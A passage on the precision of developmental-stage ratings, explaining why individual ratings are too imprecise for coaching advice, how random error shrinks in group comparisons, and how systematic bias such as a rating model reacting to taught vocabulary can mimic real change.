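If ratings correlate at 0.60 with true stages, the typical error is 0.40 of a stage, and a 95% range extends about 0.8 of a stage either way. Someone with a predicted stage of 3.5 could easily be at stage 3 or stage 4. Even at a correlation of 0.90, the range extends more than 0.4 of a stage either way, so a coach could not safely base advice on a difference of half a stage.

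Random errors matter much less for group averages. If a researcher compares two groups of 200 people and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.05 of a stage. The study would usually detect a real difference of 0.15 of a stage.

Errors that affect one group more than the other do not shrink in this way. A comparison of native speakers with second-language writers could find a large, statistically clear difference that came entirely from fluency. Random assignment removes such differences at the start of a study, but the programme being tested can create new ones. A leadership course might teach participants to talk about their "values", "assumptions" and "competing commitments", and a model that responds to vocabulary would then rate them as more developed after a few weeks. To check for this, the researcher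 could teach the same vocabulary to a comparison group that does not take the rest of the course. If ratings rose equally in both groups, the course would have changed how participants write, but there would be no evidence that it had changed how they reason.
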